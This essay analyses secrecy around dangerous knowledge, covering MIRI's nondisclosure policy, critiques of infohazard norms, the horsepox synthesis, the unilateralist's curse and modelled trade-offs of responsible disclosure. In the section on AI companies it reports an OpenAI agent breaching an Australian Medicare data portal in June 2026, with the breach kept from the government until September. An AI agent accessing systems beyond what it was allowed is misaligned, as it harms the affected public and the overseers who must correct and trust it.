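Some secrets benefit only the people who keep them. In the early sixteenth century Scipione del Ferro, a mathematician in Bologna, found a way to solve one type of cubic equation and told only a few people, including his student Antonio Maria Fior. The method posed no danger to anyone, but mathematicians competed for money and posts in public contests, so a method that nobody else had was worth keeping secret. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest, but Tartaglia worked out the method himself shortly beforehand and won. Tartaglia later told Gerolamo Cardano, who promised to keep it secret but published it in 1545, after learning that del Ferro had found it first.

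These mathematicians could prove that they knew something by winning contests. The LessWrong writer jessicata, MadHatter's main influence, mentions these contests in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. She complains that people there who implied they had dangerous knowledge offered no comparable proof, but still used the impression that they knew more to dismiss those who disagreed.

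A commenter in a related discussion suggested three ways to give such proof without revealing the secret. The holder could demonstrate what the secret makes possible, let an independent expert examine it in private, or publish other work that is equally impressive. A demonstration is a poor choice for an idea hazard, because it reveals to everyone that the thing can be done. Private examination lets one more person know the secret, but at the leak rates estimated earlier, one careful expert adds little risk.

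### MIRI's closed research

In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

Only two of the five reasons Soares gave concerned danger. The other three were that MIRI was in a hurry, that its half-finished ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and that researchers could work faster if they did not have to explain themselves. He compared these ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the physics into a few equations.

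Soares worried that insights into controlling AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic guards against rounding errors by calculating a lower and an upper bound for each result, but it does not make any calculation faster, so publishing a discovery of that kind would be safe. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

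The other reason was psychological. Researchers tended to avoid ideas they feared might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing said would be repeated outside. On this account, secrecy among a few can lead to safety research that would not otherwise happen, a benefit that rule 4 leaves out.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support. The longer it waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it. He still expected the policy to speed up the research overall.

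jessicata had left before this announcement, but MIRI had already become secretive. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls that it told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit to having one. They were to go to an executive, who would connect people whose projects were similar. Her main objection, in *Occupational Infohazards*, is that MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors on the strength of extraordinary claims about its importance. It withheld the information they needed to judge those claims because the information was dangerous, and it also withheld whatever would have let them judge the danger.

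Some commenters defended the secrecy by noting that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what their work requires, which limits the damage from mistakes and does not imply that anyone is untrustworthy. Others said that an organisation should set its rules before it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late. jessicata answered that the ban on asking concealed only which researchers had secret projects, and that the contents would have been just as safe if researchers had said they had one without describing it. Soares wrote that jessicata was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations.

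Her point about the ban is convincing. Knowing who has secrets helps a spy choose whom to approach, but that is a weak reason to stop colleagues in a small research group from discussing their work. Her broader objection applies to any secret whose holders use it to ask for money or deference, since a donor would hear the same explanation whether or not the danger was real.

When MIRI adopted the policy, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, who thought it useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

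That result is hard to interpret, since plenty of open research fails too. But if the secrecy was meant to give MIRI an advantage, it gave very little. It also kept most outsiders from helping to work out which of his three explanations was right.

### Status and lone geniuses

A secret can give its holders status even if it has no practical use. The AI researcher Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, argues that calling an idea an infohazard makes its owner look clever and responsible, while nobody else can check whether the idea works. He compares infohazards to assets that nobody can "short", or bet against, so people overvalue them.

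Colleagues had often told him that an idea was extremely dangerous, but when they described it, he learned that it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. Someone who considers an idea too dangerous to pursue has little reason to search the literature for it. Failed experiments also tend to go unpublished, so an idea missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

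Beren would therefore accept that an AI idea is an information hazard only with strong evidence that it advances AI capabilities substantially, works in real systems at scale, is largely unknown in the field and has no use for safety. He still thinks anyone who discovers a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet.

His demand for a test makes sense in machine learning, where an experiment may take only some time and computing power. But testing whether Byrnes's pandemic recipe was dangerous would mean making the virus. The fourth condition would also lead people to publish an idea that helped safety slightly and capabilities enormously. These rules are better for stopping exaggerated claims than for handling the rare finding that really is an information hazard.

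Beren also thinks strict secrecy relies on a false picture of science, in which one genius solves the whole problem. Most fields advance because many people build on one another's work. A common proposal is to share sensitive ideas within a small circle of trusted experts, but he doubts that the experts who are prominent when a field begins will produce most of its later insights. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk in 1905 and would have had nothing to work with if professors at a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves. If only the machine learning experts of 2012 had known about later advances, most people who have since contributed could not have entered the field.

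Readers on LessWrong replied that fields differ, citing Claude Shannon as a counterexample. In 1948 he published most of the central results of information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and nobody else seems to have been close to finding them. Others thought that engineers would soon have found the practical techniques without him. Both views may be right, since a new theory may depend on one unusual person while its applications take the work of thousands of people.

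The argument about lone geniuses weakens rule 4 in one respect. If progress depends on many people, a small group that stops sharing will seldom stay ahead for long. Its secrecy may still slow down everyone who could have used its results. Beren believes such secrecy hurts safety research more than the rest of AI, because capabilities researchers are far more numerous and have generally shared their results freely.

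Most of his essay assumes good faith, but he also describes how leaders could abuse secrecy. They could defend an odd decision by claiming the reasons are too dangerous to share, keep employees apart so that nobody notices a pattern of misconduct, or use the confidentiality rules against a whistleblower. Written rules make this somewhat harder. Under Conjecture's policy, every internal project is labeled secret, private or public, and staff who are unsure ask the project leader or an appointed coordinator. But whoever assigns the labels still has power over colleagues who cannot see what the labels conceal.

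### Costs to safety itself

Secrecy can also increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue this about biology in a guide to sharing risky information, which gives similar space to the dangers of openness. Researchers who never hear that a virus is more dangerous than they thought will not update their safety procedures. Talented people may avoid a field that looks empty because nobody in it can discuss the work.

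Dangerous work is also harder to stop if nobody outside knows about it. In the early 1970s a graduate student told other scientists about her laboratory's plan to carry bacterial genes into animal cells with a virus. One of them, Robert Pollack, warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, about a risk that the laboratory had not fully thought through. Berg postponed the experiment and later helped to organise the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. If the student had kept the plan within her group, the experiment might have gone ahead. Crawford and colleagues also cite the poisoning of hundreds of restaurant customers in Oregon in 1984 by followers of the guru Rajneesh. Investigators learned the true source only after a leader of the movement publicly asked for an inquiry into its laboratory.

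Dividing work into compartments, as was done at Oak Ridge during the war, has the related drawback that people who see only one step cannot object to the result. Crawford and colleagues imagine a company that lets customers order laboratory work in separate pieces with a high degree of privacy. A customer could order a series of steps that each look harmless, and no employee would realise what they were helping to make until it was finished.

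Gregory Lewis, a specialist in biosecurity (the prevention of biological attacks and accidents), agreed with most of the guide but disputed one of its premises. He said that discretion in his field often has little to do with infohazards. Officials and established experts have strong interests in the subject, and a careless newcomer can discredit a good proposal or offend the people whose support it needs. A co-author of the guide replied that people had repeatedly cut short her conversations about disease by raising infohazards, even when she was careful.

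Lewis's account partly supports MadHatter, since protecting a reputation or a coalition is a kind of advantage. But such discretion may also be the only way to get a useful safety measure adopted. Lewis also recommends asking somebody else before sharing information, because the risks are hard to judge and people make mistakes. Rule 4 doesn't account for this benefit of consulting someone, and under rule 5 the conversation triggers the duty to publish. A discoverer who wanted to avoid that duty would have to decide alone, without a second opinion that could guard against the unilateralist's curse, in which one overconfident person acts for everybody.

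### What a health agency would gain

Byrnes challenged rule 4 most directly. MadHatter had said that someone who reported a pandemic recipe to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) should wait as long as the agency asked, unless it seemed to be stalling to get an unwarranted first-mover advantage. Byrnes asked what that advantage could be, since the CDC was not going to release a pandemic. He expected the agency to ask for silence and return to its work on vaccines, monitoring and tests. He then asked MadHatter what harm would follow if nobody ever published the recipe.

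MadHatter replied that they were "mostly on the same page there" and changed the subject to AI. MadHatter now worried that the National Security Agency or a similar body would be first to use powerful language models to win public support for atrocities, as MadHatter believed American propaganda had done during the Vietnam War. Byrnes pointed out that he was still talking about the pandemic. MadHatter named no harm that would come from keeping the recipe secret.

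The two examples differ in what a holder can do with the secret. A persuasive language model is useful to a government or company that has it, and more useful if nobody else does. Releasing a virus that spreads everywhere would endanger the person who released it, so the recipe appeals mainly to people who want destruction for its own sake. A group that keeps such a recipe secret has little to gain by using it, and everyone else benefits from the secrecy.

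| Secret | What holders can do with it | Who benefits from the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A broken enemy cipher | Read the enemy's messages | The holders and their allies |
| An unpatched software flaw | Attack computers or get them repaired | The public, if the holders are arranging a repair |
| An easy pandemic recipe | Very little, unless they want mass death | Nearly everyone |
| A better way to train AI | Build stronger models at lower cost | The holders, and others if misuse is a serious risk |
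| An AI accident | Prevent a repeat and protect their reputation | Mostly the holders |

The division has exceptions. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, so a state may want a pathogen that seems useless to everyone but fanatics. A government that already had a vaccine would have less to fear from releasing the disease. Holders inside a defensive agency can also be dangerous. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he died before any trial and some experts still doubt that conclusion. These cases are good reasons to limit the number of holders and watch them closely, but not to publish, which would give the same means to far more people.

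Rule 4 is also wrong to assume that a secret kept for advantage cannot protect anyone. A company that hides a method to stay ahead of its competitors may also keep it from someone who would misuse it. The company's motive is a reason to doubt what it says about the danger, but how dangerous the method is depends on who else would use it and for what.

### What AI companies withhold

AI companies have cited both safety and competition as reasons for secrecy, sometimes in the same sentence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it cited competition as well as safety for withholding the model's size, training data and training method. Readers cannot tell from that explanation how much each reason mattered, or which details OpenAI would have published if it had no competitors.

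In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, along with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a description of its training. OpenAI's lead over public knowledge had lasted about four months. Rule 4 fairly describes this case, since secrecy gave OpenAI a temporary advantage and did little to protect anyone else.

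Mozilla's early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it used to repair Firefox, fits the rule much less well. Anthropic may well have gained prestige, but Firefox's users were safer because attackers did not get the model on the same day. MadHatter's own plan for AI also includes some waiting. In a comment, MadHatter writes that the safest course would be to solve the alignment problem, then build the AI, and publish both within a few days of each other. Anyone who had the AI first would have to keep it secret until there was a way to control it.

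Outsiders can check some of what the companies keep secret, on terms that the companies largely set. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's hidden reasoning and gave it background information that the public did not get. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. This is the private examination by an independent expert that the LessWrong commenter proposed, except that OpenAI could veto the report.

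California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, reduces that discretion a little. Large developers must publish their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the omissions as far as they can, including which reason applies, and keep the full text for five years. A company can therefore withhold information for profit as well as for safety. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which partly addresses Beren's worry about whistleblowers.

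The interests of a company and the public are most likely to conflict over accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

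If OpenAI knew about the breach before September, it is hard to see whom its silence protected. The government could not repair the weakness in the portal without knowing about it. Details of the weakness might have helped other attackers, but that would be a reason to keep them from the public until the repair, not from the government. The Californian law may not have helped, because its duty to report incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the reports go to an office in California.

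## When holders disagree about publishing

People who share a secret may all want to protect the public and still disagree about whether publishing would do so. Any one of them can publish alone, so the secret lasts only if they all stay silent. It can end because one honest holder thought hard about it and reached a different conclusion from the rest.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing could help others develop defences or build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details spread.

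They call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a harmful step alone, somebody is too likely to take it, because the person with the most favourable view of it decides for everyone. Suppose publication would in fact do harm, and each of *n* holders, judging independently, has a probability *q* of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so

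chance of publication = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 5%, the chance is 5% with one holder, 10% with two and 40% with ten.

The formula has the same form as the yearly hazard of a leak, but *q* measures errors of judgement. Someone who leaks may be careless, resentful or bribed, whereas a unilateralist may lock up every document, never gossip, and still publish after months of thought. Hiring discreet people and punishing carelessness can lower an organisation's leak rate, but neither reduces *q*. The curse can occur even if holders are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic, because only the most optimistic estimate determines whether the information is published. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

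In the paper's fuller model, *q* depends on how harmful publication would be. Each holder's estimate is the true value plus a random error from a bell curve. If the harm equals one standard deviation of that error, a single holder has a 16% chance of misjudging it as a benefit, and the chance that at least one of four holders publishes is about 50%. If the harm is three times as large, the chance for four holders is only about 0.5%. The curse is therefore worst for findings whose harm is hard to judge, unlike Byrnes's pandemic recipe, which few people would sincerely mistake for something beneficial.

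Holders can also change their minds. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission might produce an enormously powerful explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues in Britain. According to the paper, this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat. If holders reconsider every few years, a single value of *q* understates the risk.

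In notes on information hazards that the project incubator Nonlinear collected, Corey Wood suggests that the curse favours less secrecy because the idea will get out regardless. This argument resembles rule 3, but even ten holders who each have a 5% chance of revealing a secret have a 60% chance of keeping it. Florian Dorner replies in the same notes that more openness would probably make people more likely to reveal information hazards.

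### Discussing, holding back and voting

Holders can try to resolve their disagreement by sharing their evidence and reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues point out that they may still disagree afterward, and that they may not know who the other holders are. With an information hazard, they may also disagree about whether to tell more people at all.

A holder can also correct for the curse without contacting anyone. Publishing makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, so each holder should judge the idea assuming everyone else has rejected it. In one version of the model, a sole holder should publish whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two holders, each should publish only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, only if it is at least one standard deviation above.

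*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that if all the holders reason this way and hold back automatically, their silence no longer shows that they think publication is harmful, so each has a reason to trust their own judgement again. The reasoning is stable only if everyone who favours publication publishes with a certain probability, which is about 15% in the post's example of 15 holders, each with a 75% chance of judging correctly. The table shows the results if publication is as likely to be good as bad and both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

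| How the 15 holders decide | Chance of publishing a harmful finding | Chance of withholding a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | Almost zero |
| Those in favour publish with about 15% probability | 43% | 18% |
| Everyone follows a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Thinking carefully alone helps, but voting helps far more because it cancels out extreme opinions. People may not even think carefully. *It Only Takes One*, by Joshua Lewis, Carter Allen and colleagues (2024), reports eight experiments on people who shared a goal but had different information. Participants were generally too ready to act alone, although some held back because they were reluctant to take sole responsibility for a bad outcome.

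A vote works only if the losers abide by it even when they still disagree, or "comply in action, defy in thought", as Bostrom's group put it. Holders who cannot communicate can imagine how a vote would go and act on that. Requiring unanimity would be a mistake because it creates the opposite curse, in which one mistaken holder can block a useful publication. If each of ten holders has an independent 5% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one will block it is about 40%.

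It is also unclear who should vote. Two of three holders may favour publishing something that almost everyone affected would oppose, but nobody can ask millions of people about a secret without revealing it.

### When the majority is wrong

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Most of the officials with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and his co-authors raise this case against their own principle. They suggest that the vote might include outsiders, and that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. But they admit that it isn't clear whether history would have gone better if everyone had deferred.

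*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives that admission more weight, arguing that dissenters already face prison, lawsuits, lost promotions and their friends' disapproval, and that a general principle of conformity would add to these already strong pressures. A commenter on the post, who advises readers to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", adds that a majority may represent very little independent thought. If nine out of ten people take their opinion from the same teacher, a vote counts that teacher's opinion nine times.

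Another commenter notes that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers described. They had their own reasons for silence, whereas the unilateralist's curse is a problem among people who share a goal. Ellsberg's case is therefore a good objection to deference when the secret is misconduct or an accident, as with the breach of the Medicare portal. The objection is much weaker when the secret is a dangerous recipe, because a recipe doesn't incriminate anyone.

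Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often handle the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He worries most about rare extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Publishing a dangerous biological method can involve all three, and later trials can't undo the publication.

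### Horsepox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Horsepox is a related virus that does not make people ill. In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made horsepox artificially. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that hoped to turn it into a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Critics feared that the same methods would help someone recreate smallpox.

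The synthesis might not have happened if the people involved had talked more. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), Evans learned in 2014 that the CDC had a natural sample. He did not pursue it because he worried that a forgotten restriction might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, said he heard about the sample only in 2017 and would not have wanted the synthesis if he had known. Evans thought they had discussed it, and said the confusion was probably his fault.

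Evans also belonged to the World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees smallpox research. He told the committee about the virus in an unscheduled presentation in November 2016, after the work was done. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending his first meeting, called it "a unilateral act". Evans answered that he had told another WHO group in 2015 about a possible contract to make a poxvirus.

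Evans and his colleagues then looked for a journal. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). At least one journal that declined it had mentioned biosecurity. PLOS One referred it to a panel of about half a dozen people, who discussed it by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well. The panel agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. It said in a statement, reproduced in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), that the study relied on known methods. Several outsiders wrote to the journal to object, and one letter asked it to hold back some details until there had been a broader discussion.

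Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that local biosafety officers, whose job was to prevent accidents in and around the laboratory, had approved work whose main danger lay in what the paper would teach readers elsewhere. He added that studying the virus as a vaccine did not require publishing the method. He also rejected the idea that the work was worthwhile because it showed that such a synthesis was possible, since the same reasoning would justify creating any new danger to prove that it exists. Journals were a poor last defence, in his view, because "it only requires one willing publication to publish it". The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to journals as well as to the holders of the information.

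In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) replied that talented scientists could already work out the method from published papers, while anyone else would still lack the training, inside knowledge and facilities. They had told the WHO about their research interests and obtained a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. They also thought governments should regulate a technology's products instead of trying to stop its progress, which is close to MadHatter's view about bottlenecks.

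If experts did not need the paper and beginners could not use it, the risk came from people in between, in the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. There may be more of them than the reply implies. Endy, an expert in a neighbouring field, said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do.

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The curse fits only in part, because it assumes that everyone is acting for the common good. Lederman said that Tonix could not communicate with investors without publishing, and an approved vaccine could have earned the company a voucher worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The curse fits the journal's panel better, because its members seem to have been sincere. They voted, but a vote among half a dozen people chosen by one journal gives little protection against an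 error they share. The curse also concerns harmful actions, and people still dispute whether this publication was harmful. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it to make smallpox.

### Infohoarders and infopandoras

Evans defended his decision openly. MadHatter expects infopandoras, who favour publication, to be less candid if they live among infohoarders. Infohoarders will keep information hazards from any infopandora they recognise, MadHatter argues, so infopandoras who want influence will hide their opinions. MadHatter predicted "seriously unproductive dynamics" and identified as an infopandora in the same post, though under a pseudonym.

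The prediction is plausible, and its effects go further than MadHatter described. Excluding declared infopandoras removes the honest ones and leaves those who are good at concealment, so a holder who wants advice can't tell whom to trust. Suppose one potential adviser in ten is a hidden infopandora. A holder who consults two people has a 19% chance of telling at least one hidden infopandora, and a holder who consults 14 has a 77% chance. But consulting fewer people leads to worse decisions. If each person judges correctly 75% of the time, a holder deciding alone is wrong in 25% of cases, a majority of three is wrong in 16%, and a majority of 15 is wrong in about 2%. Fear of hidden infopandoras therefore pushes holders towards deciding alone, which is how the curse arises.

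Hoarders who consult only other hoarders also get less varied advice. They will hear few arguments for publishing and may mistake the group's agreement for independent confirmation. Crawford and colleagues also worry that people who cannot explain their reasons for secrecy will struggle to agree on rules for it.

MadHatter also compares infohoarders to black holes for infohazards, "always growing larger and more hazardous over time". Martin Randall objected that this conflicts with rule 1, because if two living people cannot keep a secret, a community of hoarders cannot keep accumulating shared secrets.

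A weaker comparison between hoarders and black holes is still possible. Each hoarder might hold some secrets alone, which MadHatter's first rule allows. A community could also hold many shared secrets at once, even though each eventually leaks. If it learns two a year and each lasts ten years on average, its stock will level off at about 20 and grow further only if the hoarders find secrets faster or keep them longer. But hoarders would resemble black holes only if they were good at keeping secrets, and under the same rule they are not.

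### Rule 5 and a duty to consult

Rule 5 requires a holder to go through responsible disclosure with the local government, but not to consult the other holders. MadHatter would choose how long to wait "as my conscience and my desire to stay out of jail dictate". In practice, each holder decides alone. Holders in different countries would also approach different governments, and the first to publish would end the secret for everyone.

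If every holder accepted rule 5, they would not disagree about publishing, but they would all publish even when they thought it harmful. If only one of ten accepted it, that one would still publish, however good the judgement of the other nine.

Under MadHatter's Rule 5, the existence of a second holder also creates the duty to publish, whereas in the theory of the curse it is a reason for caution, because the other person could have published and has not. That silence is only weak evidence against publishing if the other person made the discovery yesterday, hopes to profit from it or is waiting for somebody else to decide. The simplest way to find out why they haven't published is to ask them.

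A duty to consult would require a holder to talk to the other holders before publishing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure that could be adapted for this. A committee of at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert decides whether to withhold a result. Its members sign an entry in a public log, which leaves out the dangerous content. The log makes it harder to use danger as an excuse for withholding a result, but with an idea hazard, outsiders could learn from even a vague entry that there is something to find. Consultation also increases the number of holders, although a few careful ones add little to the risk of a leak.

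The duty to consult would have to include a duty to abide by the result. If holders may listen to everyone and then publish anyway, the most optimistic one still decides, though perhaps with better information. Bostrom and his co-authors consider a similar problem in a vote among five countries, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding that country, since only the others would be giving up some of their freedom to act. By the same reasoning, hoarders in MadHatter's divided community would have good reason to exclude someone who will publish regardless of the vote, but not someone who argues for publication and will accept losing. If they admitted infopandoras who accept the vote, fewer would need to hide their views.

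## Choosing between silence, limited disclosure and publication

Holders who have agreed to abide by a joint decision still have to decide what to do. Rule 5 would settle this in advance by having them tell the local government, wait for a time, and then publish. This procedure comes from computer security, where it has worked well, but its success depends on conditions that many other dangers do not meet.

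### How the procedure works for software

The finder of a software flaw first confirms that it is real, usually by writing code that triggers it, and then reports it privately to the program's maker. If the maker does not answer, or if the flaw affects the products of dozens of companies, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts everyone concerned. The maker reproduces the flaw, works out which versions have it, and writes and tests a patch, while the two sides agree on a publication date. On that date the maker releases the patch and tells users how urgent it is. The finder publishes the technical details then or a few weeks later, when more people have installed the patch. Other programmers can use the details to learn from the mistake, and companies can use them to check whether anyone has already exploited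 the flaw against them.

Agreeing on when to publish a software flaw used to be the hardest part of disclosing it. In the 1990s software makers often ignored private reports for months, and some threatened to sue the people who sent them. Some researchers responded by posting flaws on public mailing lists as soon as they found them, which led to quick patches but helped attackers in the meantime. As a compromise, the CERT Coordination Center adopted a fixed deadline of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and many others copied it.

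The 90-day deadline is a convention, long enough for most makers to write and test a patch but short enough to put pressure on them. Google reported in 2019 that makers had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws Project Zero had found. After publishing a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to patch it, the team added a grace period of up to 14 days for patches that were nearly ready. Since 2021 it has usually given users another 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the details. For flaws that attackers are already using, Google gives makers only seven days.

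A disclosure deadline works as a threat because the maker can avoid embarrassment by fixing the flaw. If nobody can write a patch, carrying out the threat helps only attackers. When a repair is difficult but possible, finders tend to wait longer. Google told chip makers in June 2017 about the processor flaws now known as Spectre and Meltdown, and the companies agreed to go public on 9 January 2018. They had to do so six days early because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out roughly what they were for.

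### "90 days, plus or minus a few decades"

When Byrnes pressed the case of the pandemic recipe, MadHatter settled on a wait of 90 days "plus or minus a few decades", depending largely on how the CDC responded. Byrnes's own limit for the recipe was "Infinity". MadHatter also allowed the discoverer to limit the wait, in case the finding gave the government an offensive capability it might use "too much". For a danger from AI, MadHatter guessed that the NSA was the right agency, but did not know what would count as a secure channel to it.

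MadHatter's answer abandons most of rule 5. If the agency cooperates, the discoverer waits for as long as it asks, so a duty to report replaces the duty to broadcast. During those decades the discoverer and the agency's staff would share a secret, which is a power play under rule 4.

The main remaining purpose of the 90-day deadline is to penalize an agency that refuses to talk. MadHatter thought health agencies would have to engage with "crazy ideologues" if they wanted good relations with the world's mad scientists. Project Zero makes a similar threat, but its deadline embarrasses the company that failed to write the patch. Publishing a pandemic recipe would punish the public for the CDC's refusal to talk.

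At one point MadHatter restricted the case for publishing to a pandemic "already in full swing". Byrnes answered that by then it would hardly matter who knew how to make the virus, and that he was worried about new viruses that nobody was immune to. He suggested that MadHatter should have argued only that many things people call infohazards are not, and gone through examples. MadHatter stood by the post as clarified in the comments. Given those clarifications, the two would do much the same thing with the recipe as long as the CDC remained cooperative.

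### Three options over twenty years

Martin Randall commented that a discoverer could tell nobody, tell everybody, or follow a responsible disclosure process. Randall favoured the third option while assuming that the authorities do not share the discoverer's values, and left the expected values "as an exercise for the reader". Nobody has the numbers needed to calculate them, but invented numbers can show what the choice depends on.

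Suppose that misuse of the finding would cause a disaster, and follow each option for 20 years in yearly steps, on these assumptions:

- Once the method is public, there is a 5% chance of misuse each year until a defence is in place.
- Defenders need four years to build a defence, counted from when they learn of the danger. The defence then works completely.
- Each year there is a 10% chance that an outsider rediscovers the method and publishes it.
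- Telling a few defenders raises the yearly chance of exposure from 10% to 12%.
- If the method becomes public during one year, misuse can begin in the next.

Six holders would add about the same extra two percentage points if each had a leak rate of 0.4% a year, the higher of the rates estimated earlier from exposed scandals. At the published FBI rate, it would take about 90 holders to add that much.

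If the discoverer publishes at once, attackers and defenders learn of the method at the same time, and misuse is possible for four years. The chance of misuse in that period is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

If the discoverer tells nobody, the four dangerous years begin only when an outsider publishes. There is a 12% chance that no outsider publishes within 20 years. Adding up the other possibilities gives a 16% chance of misuse, only slightly lower than for publication. Silence postpones the dangerous period, but the defenders will have made no preparations when it begins.

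If the discoverer tells a few defenders, they start work immediately, and the method is dangerous only if it gets out before they finish. If it gets out in the first year, it is dangerous for three years, which contributes 0.12 × (1 − 0.95³), or 1.7%, to the total risk. Exposure in the second year contributes 1.0% and in the third 0.5%, so the total is about 3%.

The table adds a defence that takes ten years and a danger against which no defence is possible.

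| Time needed for a defence | Publish at once | Tell nobody | Tell a few defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 19% | 16% | 3% |
| Ten years | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| No defence is possible | 64% | 40% | 44% |

Telling defenders is by far the best option when a defence is possible, and slightly worse than silence when it is not. A discoverer may not know which is the case. If the only possibilities are a four-year defence and none at all, telling defenders is better than silence whenever the chance of a defence is above about 23%. This assumes that the people told can build the defence. Telling the same number of colleagues who cannot build it would give a 17% chance of misuse, slightly worse than telling nobody, even where a four-year defence is possible.

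When no defence is possible, secrecy can only delay misuse. Without the 20-year limit, the first misuse comes after an average of 20 years if the discovery is published immediately, 30 years if the discoverer stays silent and about 28 years if a few others know.

The same assumptions can be used to test the security industry's 90-day deadline, under which the discoverer tells the defenders and publishes 90 days later, whether or not a defence is ready. If a defence takes four years, the deadline reduces the chance of misuse from 18.5% to about 17.5%. If no defence is possible, the chance barely changes from 64%. Nearly all the benefit of responsible disclosure comes from waiting until the defence is ready.

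Publication could still be better if it brought in more people and so sped up the defence. To match the 3% for private disclosure, though, it would have to shorten the work from four years to less than eight months, which may be realistic for a bug in popular open-source software but is harder to imagine for a vaccine.

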